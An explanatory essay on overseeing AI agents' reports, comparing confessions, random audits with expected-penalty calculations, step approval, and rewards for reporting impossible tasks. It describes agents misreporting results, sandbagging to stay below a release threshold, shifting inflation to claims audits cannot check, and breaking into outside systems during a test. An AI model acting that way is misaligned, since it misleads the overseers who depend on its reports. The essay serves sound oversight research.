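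A judge can apply the same idea to the subscription company's summary. At seven in the morning, it can give the agent credit for honestly stating that nobody knows yet how many customers will stay. But an agent can write that sentence whether its emails kept customers or drove them away.

### Faults the agent hasn't noticed

An agent can't confess a mistake it hasn't detected. OpenAI found that almost all the missing confessions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't recognised its mistake. An agent that mistakes the gym's thank-you page for proof of cancellation could honestly report success and still be wrong. DeepSeek had wrongly concluded in its reasoning that its charts were fast enough, so it might have confessed to inventing a benchmark result but not to missing the time limit.

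It's also unclear how much of the improvement is honesty. Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a later round of training. The largest change was that the model more often said plainly that a goal had failed, instead of saying it was unsure. More careful checking would also produce that change. On one test, confessions seemed to get worse. The model admitted giving wrong answers, but often didn't explain that it was trying to stay below a score at which its developer would refuse to release it. Barak and colleagues describe most of these omissions as borderline cases. They also warn that a model may answer the questions it is asked in a confession and never mention a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

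Asking a model for another account may add little. In *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026), a model was prompted, without special training, to write a structured self-report alongside its ordinary answer, and the two matched. This is only one case study, and the model wrote both in a single response.

Training for honesty can also have side effects. Chaurasia, Tan and Li studied a related method that fine-tunes a model on conversations where it answers a question, sometimes falsely, and then reports whether it lied. The fine-tuned model made more factual mistakes on similar questions. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this risk by training honest reporting into an add-on that is inactive while the main model works, so the training can't change that work.

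### Auditing a random sample

A company that can't afford to check every run closely may be able to check some. It could phone the gym about one cancellation in ten, or have a specialist spend a week on one market overview in twenty. How many it needs to audit depends on what the agent stands to gain.

Suppose inflating a report gains the agent 3 points, and an audit that exposes the inflation costs it 10. The company audits a random share $q$ of runs, and each audit catches a share $d$ of the inflated reports. Inflation then costs $10qd$ points on average, so honesty pays when

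$$10qd > 3$$

Audits must cover more than 30% of runs if they catch every inflated report ($d = 1$), and more than half if they catch only 60%.

The condition becomes $13qd > 3$ if an agent that fails an audit also loses the 3 points it gained, as in the model in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026).

| Inflated reports an audit catches | Audit rate needed if the agent keeps its gain | Audit rate needed if it loses its gain |
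|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | 23% |
| 60% | 50% | 38% |
| 30% | No rate is enough | 77% |
| 20% | No rate is enough | No rate is enough |

A larger penalty can make up for fewer audits. At a 10% audit rate and 60% detection, the penalty in the first version must exceed 50 points. But large penalties do harm when audits make mistakes. If an audit wrongly flags a share $f$ of honest reports, the condition becomes $10q(d-f) > 3$. With $d$ at 60% and $f$ at 20%, the company has to audit more than 75% of runs. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, derives a similar condition for fines during training. When hidden cheating increases reward, a fine can stop it only if the monitor flags it more often than honest behaviour.

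Companies will be tempted to spend their audits on the boldest claims, which would let an agent avoid scrutiny by claiming less or leaving out unfavorable details. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) examines this problem in models that report which factors influenced an answer. If a verifier mostly checks the factors a model calls important, the model can keep a factor from being checked by reporting that it had no influence. When 10% of the audits were assigned without regard to the report, honesty scored better than complete suppression in almost every test case. That percentage is specific to the paper's scoring scheme. With the stakes above, an agent that inflated its claims would lose at most 1 point on average from a 10% chance of an audit, and would still come out 2 points ahead.

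### When the auditor can't see the outcome either

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) assumes that an agent has no reason to misreport if it knows it will be audited. This assumption fails if the auditor can't establish the truth. On the morning after the run, $d$ may be close to zero for the claim that the campaign has secured two hundred customers, while it is high for the message count.

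Because of this difference, a penalty can shift inflation to results that are harder to check instead of stopping it. Suppose the company audits half of all runs, and an audit catches 90% of inflated message counts but only 20% of inflated forecasts. Inflating either one gains 3 points, but the expected penalty is 4.5 points for the count and only 1 for the forecast, so training will favour inflating the forecast. Doubling the penalty doesn't help, because inflating the forecast still yields a net gain of 1 point, and its advantage over inflating the count grows from 3.5 points to 7. Hochberg shows that penalties can generally favour concealed cheating over open cheating when the gap in detection is large enough to outweigh what the agent loses by concealing it. The developer then sees fewer violations and may think the penalty has worked. Penalising suspicious passages in a model's written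 reasoning can likewise teach it to hide them.

If the agent can't alter the record, an audit of it can still expose tests that never ran, complaints that the agent closed without replying, and errors missing from the summary. *Signed RL Environments* (2026) provides training tasks in which the record can reveal such failures. In one, an agent must report test results honestly, but the easy way to look finished breaks a requirement, and the violation is visible only in the record.

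The auditor can also check whether the agent had grounds for claiming two hundred customers. If the company penalises unsupported claims as well as false ones, $d$ rises for any figure the agent made up. But $d$ stays low if the agent can point to plausible but misleading evidence, such as a rise in logins.

### Paying an agent to say it can't

Hochberg also analyses a reward for reporting that a task is impossible, with checks on a share of those reports to stop agents from giving up too easily. Suppose honest work is worth 0.8 points if the task turns out to be solvable and nothing otherwise. Hidden cheating averages 0.4. A report that the task is impossible earns 0.5, unless a check shows that the task was solvable, in which case it earns nothing. If the company checks 40% of such reports, the agent can expect:

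| Chance that the task is solvable | Honest work | Hidden cheating | Reporting it impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.48 |

Cheating never beats both honest options, but changing how many reports are checked can easily upset this balance. With no checks, the agent does better by giving up on a task it has a 60% chance of solving. With checks on 80% of reports, cheating becomes the best choice on a task with a 40% chance of being solvable.

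Hochberg notes that OpenAI is moving in this direction after an incident in July 2026, when agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for solutions. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Under OpenAI's new grading, a model can also earn reward by spotting that a task is faulty, asking what the user meant, or stopping without causing harm.

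The calculation assumes that a check always reveals whether the task was solvable. That is reasonable for many programming tasks, but much less so for the subscription company, which can't easily show that a better campaign would have kept more customers.

### Which one fits which task?

| Method | What someone has to observe | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Step approval | Each proposed step, before its results | The overseer approves a bad idea that sounds good, or rejects a good one |
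| Confession | The work and the agent's separate account of it | The agent hasn't noticed the fault, or the judge would miss it |
| Random audit | A sample of runs, with records the agent can't edit | The agent inflates the claims that an audit can't check |

Audits suit outcomes that exist but are hidden or expensive to judge, because a phone call or a week of a specialist's time can reveal the true results for a sample. Step approval suits work where people understand the steps better than they can measure the results. Confessions are most useful when an agent can report a shortcut that its evaluator would struggle to find.

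A company can combine these checks, but an agent that passes all three can still fail at its task. Suppose the manager approves the discount emails because they sound sensible. The agent sends 3,000 of them, reports that number accurately and admits that it doesn't know whether they will work, and an auditor confirms every line of the report. The emails may still have prompted more customers to cancel than they persuaded to stay.
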